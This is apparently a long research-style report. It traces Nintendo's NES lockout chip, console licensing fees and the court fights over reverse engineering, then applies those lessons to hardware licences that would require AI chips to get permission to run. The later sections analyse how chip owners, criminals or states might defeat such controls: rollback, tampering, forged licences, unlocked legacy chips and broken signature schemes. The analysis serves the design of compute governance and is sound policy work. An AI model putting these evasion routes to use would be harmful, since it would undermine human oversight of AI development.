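The Multiplayer console appeared in 1993 at $700, while competing machines cost $150 to $200. Analysts praised the technology, but few people bought the console and few publishers wrote games for it. The company stopped selling console technology in 1996 and filed for bankruptcy in 2003. *PONG* concludes that cheap games cannot make up for an expensive console, and that subsidising consoles with fees charged to publishers is more profitable.

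The 3DO case is weaker evidence against low royalties than it looks, because the company changed two things at once. It charged publishers little, and it left the hardware to manufacturers that had no reason to sell it at a loss, since the game royalties went to 3DO. Publishers probably stayed away because few people owned the console, and a $200 console with the same low royalty might have done well. The case does show that a cheap console depends on royalties, because Matsushita could not afford to sell the machine at a loss without a share of what people later spent on games.

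### When games became downloads

A downloaded game has no cartridge or disc to count. From the mid-2000s, console makers opened their own online stores, where they commonly kept 30 percent of the price and passed the rest to the publisher.

The commission on downloads is a royalty on sales, but the platform maker runs the store and takes the buyer's payment, so it doesn't need the publisher's figures and cannot go unpaid. On 40,000 downloads at $50 each, a 30 percent commission comes to $600,000, or $15 a copy. That is not much less than the $17.50 in the cartridge example, but the publisher owes nothing on copies it fails to sell. The commission also replaces the retailer's margin and the cost of manufacturing, so a publisher can pay the platform maker more per copy and still be better off.

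The change suggests that Nintendo collected payment early partly because games were physical goods. Once console makers handled sales themselves, they could charge on each sale instead and lose little. Income from sales also gave them a new reason to compete for players. *Ecosystem Competition*, a theoretical model of rival consoles that earn money from game sales, finds that this income makes them subsidise players more heavily. Royalties also raise the licence fees that publishers pay. Some of what console makers collect from publishers may therefore reach players through cheaper consoles.

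### Microsoft's fee on every PC

Under the per-processor licence that Microsoft used with many PC makers in the early 1990s, a manufacturer paid Microsoft a fee for every computer it shipped with a given type of processor, whatever software the computer carried. Like the cartridges on which Nintendo charged its royalty, these computers were easy to count. Microsoft defended the licence partly as a guard against piracy, since a PC sold without an operating system might end up running an illegal copy of Microsoft's.

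The fee made rival operating systems hard to sell. If Microsoft charged $15 per processor, a PC maker that installed a competitor's $10 system would pay $25 in total, because it would still owe Microsoft $15. Even a free rival would save the PC maker nothing. The US Justice Department sued in July 1994, and Microsoft settled at once, agreeing to give up per-processor licences. A court gave the settlement final approval in 1995.

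Nintendo's royalty was hard on publishers because they paid it even on NES cartridges that never sold, but they owed Nintendo nothing on cartridges they made for Sega. Nintendo kept games off rival consoles through its two-year exclusivity rule, not the royalty. Microsoft drew an antitrust case by charging PC makers a royalty even on computers they shipped with a competitor's operating system.

The same distinction would matter for a fee on AI chips. If Nvidia charged for each operation on its own chips, a cloud company could avoid the fee by moving the work to AMD's. Moving the work wouldn't avoid the fee if Nvidia charged for every AI chip in the company's data center, including AMD's.

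## How well did the lock hold, in practice and in court?

The NES lock kept unlicensed cartridges off American consoles for about three years. In December 1988 Atari Games, which had been a licensee for a year, began selling cartridges that contained its own substitute for Nintendo's key chip. The two companies fought in court until 1994, when Atari Games became a licensee again.

### Atari Games and the Rabbit chip

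Atari Games began work on the lock in 1986, before it had a licence. According to Rader, its engineers first monitored the signals between the two chips, but could not work out the program from them. They then stripped the chips layer by layer with chemicals and read the program under a microscope as ones and zeros, but still could not decipher it well enough. Sheff's history of Nintendo, *Game Over* (1993), quotes one engineer who recommended stopping unless there was a "specific profit motivation".

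The company then took a licence. Its executives asked to release more than five games a year, and Nintendo refused, saying it had to treat all licensees alike. Rader dates the licence to December 1987, but Sheff says the companies signed it in January 1988. Ten days after the signing, by Sheff's account, a law firm acting for Atari Games applied to the US Copyright Office for a copy of the 10NES program.

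The Copyright Office had a copy because Nintendo had registered the program there. Howard Lincoln, a senior Nintendo executive, had been reluctant to register it because that meant depositing the code, but a copyright lawyer assured him it would be safe. Visitors could look at deposited works but not take notes, though a lawyer could obtain a copy for use in a lawsuit over the work. The application listed Atari Games as a defendant in such a suit in California, but no such suit existed. Atari Games sued Nintendo that December, and Nintendo did not sue for infringement until November 1989.

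The engineers used the copy to correct errors in their own transcription, then wrote a program called Rabbit. It ran on a different, faster processor, so they had to add pauses to keep it in time with the console. The console could not distinguish Rabbit's signals from a real key's. By August 1988 Atari Games was making cartridges with the Rabbit chip while still acting as an ordinary licensee.

Atari Games blamed the chip shortage for its break with Nintendo, saying it had received a tenth of the cartridges it could have sold. The shortage may have made the company more determined, but it was not the original reason, because Atari Games had obtained the code months before it announced its first licensed games in June 1988.

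### What the courts decided

In March 1991 Judge Fern Smith, in San Francisco, granted Nintendo a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial to a party that looks likely to win. Atari Games had to stop selling its NES cartridges and recall those it had shipped to stores, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*.

The appeals court upheld the order in September 1992 but rejected Smith's assumption that copying a program to study it was infringement. It held that such copying could be fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Copyright protects how a program is written but not the ideas and methods in it, and finding those in a chip requires copying out its ones and zeros. Atari Games had therefore done nothing illegal when it peeled chips it had bought and transcribed their contents.

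The court ruled differently on the copy from the Copyright Office, holding that making it was itself infringement because Atari Games had obtained it through a false statement. The court also held that fair use requires an authorised copy, so the defence did not cover anything the engineers derived from this one.

The Rabbit program also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own key chip in 1987, and it shut down after receiving a wrong message, though opening the console did not require this. Atari Games said it had included these features in case future consoles checked for them. The court saw them as signs of copying.

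Atari Games argued that Nintendo had misused its copyright by imposing terms such as two years' exclusivity. The appeals court rejected this defence under an old rule that anyone who asks a court for fairness must come with clean hands. Mailland uses that rule to explain why the fair use defence failed, but the court applied it to the misuse defence. Atari Games therefore lost both defences because of the false statement, and the court never had to decide whether the licence terms were an abuse.

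In a further ruling in 1993, Smith held that the signals between the chips were data, not a program, so Nintendo had no copyright in them, according to Patent Arcade's *Atari v. Nintendo*. Atari Games could copy the parts of 10NES it needed to produce those signals, but not parts that only a future console might check.

That would have opened the way for an honest imitator if Nintendo had not also patented the lock. A patent covers how an invention works, regardless of how an imitator learned about it, and Smith found that the Rabbit infringed Nintendo's. She thought Atari Games would probably prove the patent invalid as obvious, because an earlier patent described a similar electronic lock and the Famicom already used a reset pin to disable a processor, but a jury disagreed two months later.

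Nintendo still faced claims of patent misuse and antitrust violations when it settled with Atari Games in March 1994. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Nintendo, Atari Games Reach Settlement*, the companies dropped all claims, including the judgments Nintendo had won. Atari Games paid an undisclosed amount, licensed some of its patents to Nintendo and became a Nintendo licensee again.

### Why Accolade won

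Forty days after Rader's opinion, another appeals court ruled in favour of a company that had reverse-engineered a console without permission. Accolade, a publisher, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. According to Judge Reinhardt's opinion in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), Accolade considered a licence but decided against it because Sega insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games.

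Accolade bought a Genesis and three Sega cartridges, converted the programs into readable code and looked for what they had in common. Its engineers wrote a manual of what the console required, and the company used it to adapt its own games. In 1991 Sega released a version of the console that ran a cartridge only if it found the letters SEGA in a particular place. Accolade's engineers had already noticed a short piece of code in every Sega game that seemed to do nothing, and they added it to Accolade's games. The code took up 20 to 25 bytes in games of at least 500,000 bytes.

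Sega won an injunction in April 1992, but the appeals court lifted it almost five months later. Judge Reinhardt held that Accolade's copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to learn how the console worked and no other way to do so. Accolade had also started from cartridges it had bought, and its finished games contained almost none of Sega's code. The court treated the additional games as a public benefit, since copyright exists to encourage new works. Nintendo had defended its licensing on nearly the opposite ground, that players were better off with fewer games.

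The court also thought Sega's key was probably too short to be protected by copyright, whereas 10NES was an original program that Nintendo could have written in many other ways. Sega had no patent on the console either.

Sega's lock displayed a message saying that Sega had produced or licensed the game, and Sega accused Accolade of misusing Sega's trademark. Judge Reinhardt held Sega responsible for the false message because it had chosen to build its trademark into the lock. The companies settled in 1993, and Accolade took a licence too.

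Nintendo lost a case against Galoob, a toy company whose Game Genie fitted between the cartridge and the console and let players change a game, for example by giving themselves extra lives. Nintendo persuaded a court to halt sales during the case, but had to post a bond to cover Galoob's losses. After Nintendo lost, *Galoob to Pursue Nintendo's Bond* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that Galoob would seek the full $15 million, which it eventually collected.

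### The antitrust cases

American antitrust officials penalised Nintendo once, over the retail price of its console. MuckRock's *The People Versus Mario* traces the case to an inquiry that Congressman Dennis Eckart began in 1989. The Justice Department passed the matter to the FTC, which worked with the attorneys general of New York and Maryland. The charges did not cover the lockout chip, although Tech Monitor reported that the congressional inquiry had also questioned it.

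Nintendo allegedly pressed shops to charge at least $99.99 and threatened to slow deliveries to those that cut prices by as little as six cents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nintendo Agrees to Settle FTC Charges*. Nintendo settled in 1991, admitting nothing but agreeing to tell dealers that they could set their own prices.

NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, values the settlement at $29.75 million. Up to $25 million of that was in coupons for $5 off another Nintendo cartridge. Nintendo paid the states $4.75 million in cash and guaranteed that customers would redeem at least $5 million in coupons, so the settlement would cost it at least $9.75 million. Sam Tramiel, the president of Atari Corporation, complained that the deal rewarded Nintendo for fixing prices, but the FTC did not change it.

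The FTC also investigated whether Nintendo had monopolised the market. The inquiry began in 1990 and closed without action in 1992, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Says Antitrust Probe Is Dropped* (1992).

Atari Corporation, which made consoles and computers and was separate from Atari Games, brought the main private case. It sought $160 million, arguing that the exclusivity rule kept hit games off its machines. UPI (1992) reported that after an eleven-week trial the jury found that Nintendo had monopoly power but had not intended to monopolise the market, and that its licensing had caused Atari no damages. Nintendo called the verdict a vindication, but the jurors could not agree on whether the licence was an unreasonable restraint of trade. The judge declared a mistrial on that question, which left the legality of the licence open.

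Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission went further in 1995. It accused Nintendo and Sega of charging excessive prices and recommended dropping licence restrictions on independent publishers, according to The Seattle Times' *Britain Says Nintendo, Sega Guilty Of Monopoly Practices* (1995). Nintendo rejected the finding, and by then the market was already moving to new machines.

Later in the 1990s the European Commission got all three leading console makers to change their European licences. GameSpot's *European Commission Targets Sega* reports that Nintendo and then Sega stopped limiting the number of games a publisher could make. Sega also gave up approving titles unless the publisher wanted to use Sega's trademark. Sony, which had required licensees to have it manufacture their games, dropped or amended the terms the Commission objected to, according to CMS's *Sony's video game licensing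 agreements cleared*.

### What Nintendo gave up

In the United States, Nintendo dropped the exclusivity clause and relaxed the five-game cap for a few publishers. *PONG* says Nintendo also let licensees make their own cartridges, but this is less clear because Nintendo kept manufacturing to itself in its Game Boy and Nintendo 64 contracts.

Both accounts could be right if Nintendo made the concession for the NES, which was near the end of its life, but not in the contracts for its other machines. That is the most likely explanation, though only an NES licence from the early 1990s could confirm it. Sheff reports that more than a hundred companies made games for Nintendo's machines by 1992, so Nintendo had little need to attract publishers with better terms.

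### The 1998 ban on circumvention

After *Sega v. Accolade*, opening a lock was legal in the United States if the engineers worked from lawful copies and infringed no patent. Congress changed this in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or selling tools for doing so. Opening the lock can therefore be illegal even if nobody makes an illegal copy.

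The Act includes an exception for people who need to study a program to make their own software work with it. The exception would probably have covered Accolade, but courts have read it narrowly. In 2005 an appeals court denied it to programmers who had built an alternative server for Blizzard's online games, partly because the server also let in players with pirated copies.

Lexmark tried to use the Act to protect its trade in printer toner. Its printers checked for a chip in the toner cartridge, much as the NES checked for one in a game cartridge, and Static Control sold a substitute chip that let other companies refill the cartridges. Lexmark won an injunction in 2003, but an appeals court overturned it the next year because anyone who owned the printer could read its program straight from its memory without passing the check. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of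 a house whose front door has none. It controlled whether the printer worked, but not access to the program.

By this reasoning, 10NES might not have qualified either. It stopped the console from running, but anyone with the right equipment could read the game directly from the cartridge's memory. Modern console makers encrypt their games and system software, which gives them a much stronger claim to the Act's protection.

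### How later locks fared

Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, doubts that anyone can build a computer that resists attackers who have physical access to it, and the history of consoles mostly supports him. He was responding to a hacking group's claim, a year after the PlayStation 5's launch, to have obtained important keys from the console.

Sega's Dreamcast, launched in America in 1999, could play copied games by mid-2000, and Sega abandoned it in early 2001. Piracy may have contributed, but Sega was already deep in debt and facing the PlayStation 2. The lock on Sony's PlayStation 3 held for about four years, until researchers announced at the end of 2010 that they could obtain the key Sony used to sign software. Earlier that year, Sony had cited security when it removed a feature that let owners install another operating system. Owners sued, and Sony eventually agreed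 to settle for $3.75 million.

In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch that no software update could repair. Nintendo had sold about 18 million of the consoles by then. It corrected the chip in new ones, and total sales later passed 150 million. The Xbox One went about ten years without a major public break, longer than most consoles. Microsoft let owners run their own programs on it for a small fee, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it.

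The cost of these failures is hard to measure because nobody knows how many people with copied games would otherwise have bought them. American prosecutors estimated that Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for playing pirated games on the Switch and other consoles, caused at least $65 million in losses. One member, Gary Bowser, received a 40-month prison sentence in 2022 and agreed to pay Nintendo more than $14 million. Even the prosecutors' estimate is small compared with Nintendo's annual sales of billions of dollars.

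### Why licensing survived

A publisher that could open the lock still needed shops to sell its games, and Nintendo put pressure on the shops. Sheff describes how Nintendo's lawyer, John Kirby, wrote to the chairman of Toys "R" Us in January 1989 threatening to sue over the unlicensed cartridges. When the chain agreed to remove them, Kirby replied that investigators would check its stores again that afternoon. In March a judge barred Nintendo from suing retailers over patent infringement. Lunney (1989), in *Atari Games v. Nintendo*, notes that the judge relied on four terms of the licence, including the cap on new games and the rule that licensees buy their cartridges from Nintendo. An appeals court reversed the ruling.

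Nintendo also used its control over the supply of its own products to keep unlicensed games out of stores. It stopped dealing with Ames, a chain of 461 stores that bought about $10 million of Nintendo goods a year, because Ames kept selling the games. The head of Circus World, a toy chain, testified that Nintendo made him pay cash in advance while he stocked them and gave him better credit once he stopped. Atari Games said all fifteen of the largest retailers dropped its cartridges. Atari Games had reason to exaggerate, but Nintendo's own letters support much of its account. The Rabbit games still brought in about $40 million a year.

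One software executive had attended several meetings of companies that wanted to get around the lock, and said they had all "chickened out". Licensees risked retaliation as well as the cost of a lawsuit. The head of one licensee told Sheff that Nintendo would send him fewer cartridges and give his games poor coverage in its magazine if he criticised the security chip or released games for Sega. By contrast, Bing Gordon of Electronic Arts gave Nintendo's game ratings about 90 out of 100 for fairness.

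Electronic Arts showed that breaking a lock could be more useful for negotiating a licence than for selling games without one. According to its founder, Trip Hawkins, the company worked out how to make Genesis games without Sega's help, then used the threat of doing so to get a licence with lower fees and the right to make its own cartridges. Sega kept Electronic Arts as a licensee but had less control over the terms.

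Later attacks came mostly from hobbyists and pirates. A large publisher would have had little to gain from joining them, since it needed the platform maker's approval for its next game and, increasingly, access to the maker's online store. Online services also let platform makers act after a lock had failed. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s, reportedly as many as a million, from its network. The consoles could still play copied games, but their owners could no longer play online.

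Platform makers could also change the hardware. In 1991 American Video Entertainment, which sold unlicensed NES cartridges, accused Nintendo of secretly altering the console so that those cartridges no longer worked (*Competitor Cries Foul Against Nintendo*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). Nintendo said it was fighting counterfeiters. Consoles already in people's homes could still run unlicensed cartridges, but each new generation came with a new lock and drew publishers and players away from the old one. When Atari Games settled in March 1994, the Super Nintendo, which had its own lockout chip, had been on sale in America for two and a half years.

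## Can an AI chip be made to need permission to run?

Nvidia's H100 already loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. An operating licence would add a similar check to the chip's ordinary work, so that a chip with genuine firmware but no current permission would slow down or stop. Engineers have already built most of the parts this would need, for other purposes. Nobody has shown that those parts would withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to remove the restriction.

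### What current chips already check

Nvidia's signature on old firmware remains valid, so if the H100 checked only signatures, an owner could go back to a version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the chip records the oldest version it will accept in memory whose value can only increase. Engineers call this rollback protection.

The H100 can also produce an attestation, which is a report of the firmware it is running, signed with a private key unique to that chip. A customer who rents the chip from a cloud company can check the report remotely to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware. Ansari notes that the H100's protected mode covers work on a single chip but not a job spread across many, which is how developers train large models. Nvidia has suggested that later chips would remove this limit.

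The chip also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips and power draw. Paid permission has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of an Intel chip (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

All these features assume a customer who wants them to work. Under a licence, the likely attacker is the owner.

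### How an operating licence works

Suppose a vendor has built the check into its chips, and some authority holds the signing key.

1. The chip generates a large random number and gives it to its owner, who sends it to the authority. Cryptographers call such a one-time number a nonce.
2. If the authority approves, it writes a short message containing the one-time number, a budget of work and perhaps an expiry date. It signs the message and sends it back. This is the licence.
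3. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored inside it, and checks that the number matches the one it issued. A copy of last week's licence fails this test, and so does a licence for another chip.
4. The chip adds the budget to its allowance and starts work.
5. A meter reduces the allowance as the chip works.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence. In a design from RAND, an American policy institute, it falls to 1 percent of its normal performance.

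Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops arriving. To shut down a smuggled chip, the authority only has to stop signing its licences. It can't rely on sending an "off" command, because it may not know where the chip is and the new owner can keep it offline.

An expiry date is harder to enforce than a budget, because the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot set back. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, avoids this problem by setting the budget as a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which is about six days of running time at two billion cycles a second, so the budget works much like an expiry date.

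Clock cycles are easy to count and relatively hard to falsify, but they pass at the same rate whether the chip is busy or waiting for data. Counting arithmetic operations comes closer to the measure used in laws such as the EU's AI Act, but a developer might shift work to a kind of arithmetic the meter doesn't count. This is one reason O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several things at once, such as memory traffic and energy.

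*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through signed compute licences, notes that an attestation can show which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result was harmful. Nintendo's lock likewise could not detect whether a game was harmful.

### A run of 10^26 operations

A 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked, required American developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. If 100,000 chips each did 10^15 operations a second, together they would do 10^20 a second and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days.

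If each licence allows a chip 10^20 operations, it lasts 10^5 seconds, about 28 hours. Each chip's share of the run is 10^21 operations, so each chip needs ten licences. The authority signs a million licences in all, or roughly one a second.

If the authority decides on the fifth day to stop the run, every chip stops within 28 hours, provided the owner has not loaded licences in advance. A breakdown at the authority would also stop the run within 28 hours. A smaller budget would let the authority stop a run faster but would make its own failures more disruptive. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a lost connection. A single missing licence can hold up all 100,000 chips, because the chips in a large run usually have to wait for one another.

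At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the run would take 29 days. If each licence allowed a fixed number of operations, it would last proportionally longer, and each chip would still need ten licences. If each licence instead allowed 28 hours' worth of clock cycles, each chip would need 25.

The authority would see the same million licences if the developer instead ran the chips at full speed for 11.6 days to answer customers' questions. A plain operating licence limits how much a chip computes, but telling one job from another requires additional mechanisms.

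### Licensing through firmware

Petrie's 2024 design put the licence check in firmware so that it could be added to chips quickly. He thought a proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, and that the licence could be deployed within a year. He argued that it would be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because the firmware would not need to detect what the chip was computing. No vendor has announced such a licence.

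The firmware design needs no one-time number if the chip can keep a record of the licences it has used. Each licence carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last. The record has to sit in memory that the owner can't reset to an earlier state, such as the tiny one-way fuses that already hold the minimum firmware version. Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, then at ten licences per run it would exhaust them in ten runs like the one above, or less than four months of continuous work. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and the authority could no longer stop a chip quickly. Alternatively, the chip could issue a new one-time number whenever it needs permission.

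Signed firmware and rollback protection defend this design against an owner loading a version without the check. They depend on the vendor never releasing a flawed version, because a chip will accept any signed release newer than its recorded minimum. They also make the vendor's signing key more powerful than the authority's, because the authority's public key is part of the firmware and anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key or delete the check. Petrie advised against letting chip makers decide on licences because they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but his design still lets them remove the lock.

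### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls FlexHEG's secure processor the guarantee processor and describes a design that seals it in with the AI chip and the chip's memory. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. Guarantee processors on different chips can also exchange signed messages and add up their counts of operations. A developer could then prove that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations without revealing the exact figure.

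The enclosure is the main defence. If its sensors detect an attempt to get in, they wipe the secrets inside, including the private key that the chip uses to sign its reports. The chip can then no longer prove anything about itself. In a harsher version, the system also blows many microscopic fuses, which ruins the AI chip. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the guarantee processor could also block a chip if its owner failed to install a firmware update about every three months, which would give whoever issues the updates a slow remote off-switch.

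O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to detect a break-in. A mesh of conductors can line the enclosure, or a small transmitter can fill it with radio waves whose reflections change when someone opens it. The system could also derive its key from irregularities in the enclosure's material, so that damaging the wall destroys the key. Much of the research behind these methods concerned small, cool devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release that heat and still keep intruders out.

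False alarms could also be expensive. If each chip had one every hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about a thousand a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm ruined a $40,000 chip, the owner would lose $40 million a year, or 1 percent of what the chips cost, not counting the interrupted work.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

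### Thousands of switches in the silicon

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of security blocks through the AI chip instead of relying on a single guarded point. Each block runs the licensing cycle independently, with its own one-time number and an allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Each also does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time.

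A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. The blocks store only a public key, wired in at the factory, so they contain no secret to steal. However, every block needs its own licence, which raises the number of licences for the example run from a million to ten billion, or about 10,000 a second. At roughly 100 bytes each, the licences add up to a terabyte over the whole run, which is very little data for a data centre.

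Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room for protection against information leaks and deliberate electrical disturbance. He also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, while FlexHEG can concentrate its defences on one perimeter. The size problem looks manageable, since blocks five times as large would still fill only 2.5 percent of the chip.

A more serious problem is that 10,000 copies of one circuit all share any flaw in its logic. Redundancy protects against an attacker who has to break each block physically, but not against one who finds such a flaw, because the same exploit would work on every block. To address this, Petrie proposes putting several different designs on the same chip.

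### How strong the lock has to be

Once Atari Games had worked out Nintendo's lockout program, its substitute chip unlocked every console. If AI chips check public-key signatures instead, an attacker who takes them apart has to repeat the physical work on each chip.

Ansari sorts attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in the software, and signed firmware can deal with much of that. Well-funded criminal or private groups can attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing so for thousands would not be worth the cost even for them. A state could do more damage by tampering with the design or the factory, because every chip would then have the weakness. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

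Petrie aims to protect against the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a goal that could still be met if a few chips were used without permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a similar standard for firmware licences, which it presents as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI does not need to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and records that nuclear inspectors rely on. But such evidence does little against smuggling, the problem licences seem best suited to, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can check its seal.

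### What is ready and what is still research

Ansari's April 2026 survey rated twenty mechanisms by the most advanced documented version of each. Several appear at more than one level because an easier version is ready and a harder one is not.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; recognising AI training when customers cooperate; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; inspections; refusal of service by cloud companies; export controls; reporting rules for large runs |
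| Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising training that customers disguise; identity checks on customers; locating chips by software; a chip registry; attestation based on existing commercial features; limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering on the chip; attesting to a workload; proof of how a model was trained; FlexHEG; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches in hardware; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
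| Speculative | Several parties jointly signing for a training run; limits on communication built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disabling |

The third row contains nearly everything an operating licence needs. Metering doesn't rank higher, despite the H100's counters, because Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Software can reach them, and Nvidia built them for debugging. He suggests adapting them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and reserving sealed enclosures for international agreements.

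For metering and similar mechanisms, Ansari repeats an estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A programme that began when his survey appeared would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Plans for an international pause on AI depend on the same mechanisms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want chips that halt after a fixed number of operations as well as chips that need licences, but concede that not all of the hardware mechanisms are ready to deploy. They combine these with chip registries and production limits, which need no new hardware.

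### The chips already sold

Suppose chip production doubles every year and every chip made from 2030 onwards has a lock. Unlocked chips would fall from half of all chips ever made at the end of 2030 to a sixteenth at the end of 2033, but their number would fall only through wear. Ten thousand unlocked H100s could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in 116 days.

How much the old, unlocked chips matter depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to restrain the largest runs in the world, old chips will become less useful for them, since the computing used in those runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade, according to O'Gara and colleagues. If it is meant to keep developers from reaching a fixed, dangerous level of ability, the old chips become more of a problem each year, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Fine-tuning,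 the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, so even a small unlocked cluster could do a lot with a model someone else had trained.

Only firmware licensing can reach chips already in use. Petrie proposed in 2024 that governments compel owners to install the new firmware or, failing that, make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Attestation would then show whether an owner had installed it and raised the minimum version so that the old firmware no longer worked. These conditions should be effective with cloud companies, which want next year's chips. They would be less effective with smugglers, who have no warranty to lose, and vendors can't push updates to chips that never go online.

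Consumer graphics cards are another way to get around a permission requirement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, excludes them from its scope. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines converting such cards for AI work in data centres.

### When the cryptography weakens

The signature method in a lock built into a chip's hardware can't be changed, even if mathematicians later find a flaw in the method.

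In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods intended to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

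Petrie's main security block checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve method that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The companies did not say whether ECDSA is affected, but anyone designing a chip for use in the 2030s would be unwise to assume that it isn't.

An attacker who worked out the authority's private key from its public key could write valid licences for every chip that trusts that key. All 10,000 blocks on each chip would accept them, and the seals would show no damage because the attacker would not have to touch the chips. Breaking the method that protects firmware would be worse, because forged firmware could also shut a chip down or copy its owner's data, while a forged licence only lets the chip run. Breaking the method behind attestation would let an attacker fake the reports that might have revealed the forged firmware. The firmware and attestation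 risks apply to today's chips, with or without licensing.

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) raised this problem for government systems three days before the joint statement. It warned that firmware signatures, and the built-in keys that a device's other checks rely on, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that buyers who delay may have to replace the hardware. It advised buyers to insist on quantum-resistant versions now and to leave spare processing power and memory for later algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

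Choosing a newer signature scheme doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production systems used HAWK, but a chip designer who had adopted it early would have built the weakness into the hardware.

Petrie's 2025 design guards against this by mixing types of block. Some would use ECDSA, some post-quantum signatures, and some AES, a cipher in which the chip and the authority share a secret key. The rest would use no cryptographic algorithm. Each of these would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and a licence would consist of 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the block. After a hundred monthly licences, at most half of the bits would be exposed. Unlike public keys, the secrets in the AES and secret-bit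 blocks would be useful to an attacker who extracted them from the chip, but he would have to extract them block by block.

Because the chip needs nearly all its blocks to work, an attacker would have to defeat every type of block, so the lock would be about as strong as its strongest method. But a design fault or a lost key in any one type could disable the whole chip for its owner. Post-quantum blocks would also be bulkier. A signature in ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the usual form of ECDSA.

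By contrast, FlexHEG's regular firmware updates could replace a weak licence check with a better one, but an attacker who obtained the key that signs those updates could use it to remove the lock. A hardwired key avoids that risk, but nobody can repair it. If every method on a hardwired chip failed, the authority could only ask owners to replace the chips, and until they did, all the locked chips would add to the stock of unlocked ones.

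## Can permission be tied to one training run or one model?

An operating licence limits how much a chip computes, but 28 hours of training and 28 hours of inference can give the same meter reading because both consist mostly of the same arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering energy and clock cycles, but these also measure only how heavily someone has used the hardware, not why.

Some rules require knowing more than how many operations a run used. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposal to ban training a model from scratch above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning one above 10^23. Under such a rule, a run of 5 × 10^23 operations would be legal if it started from random weights but illegal if it fine-tuned an existing model.

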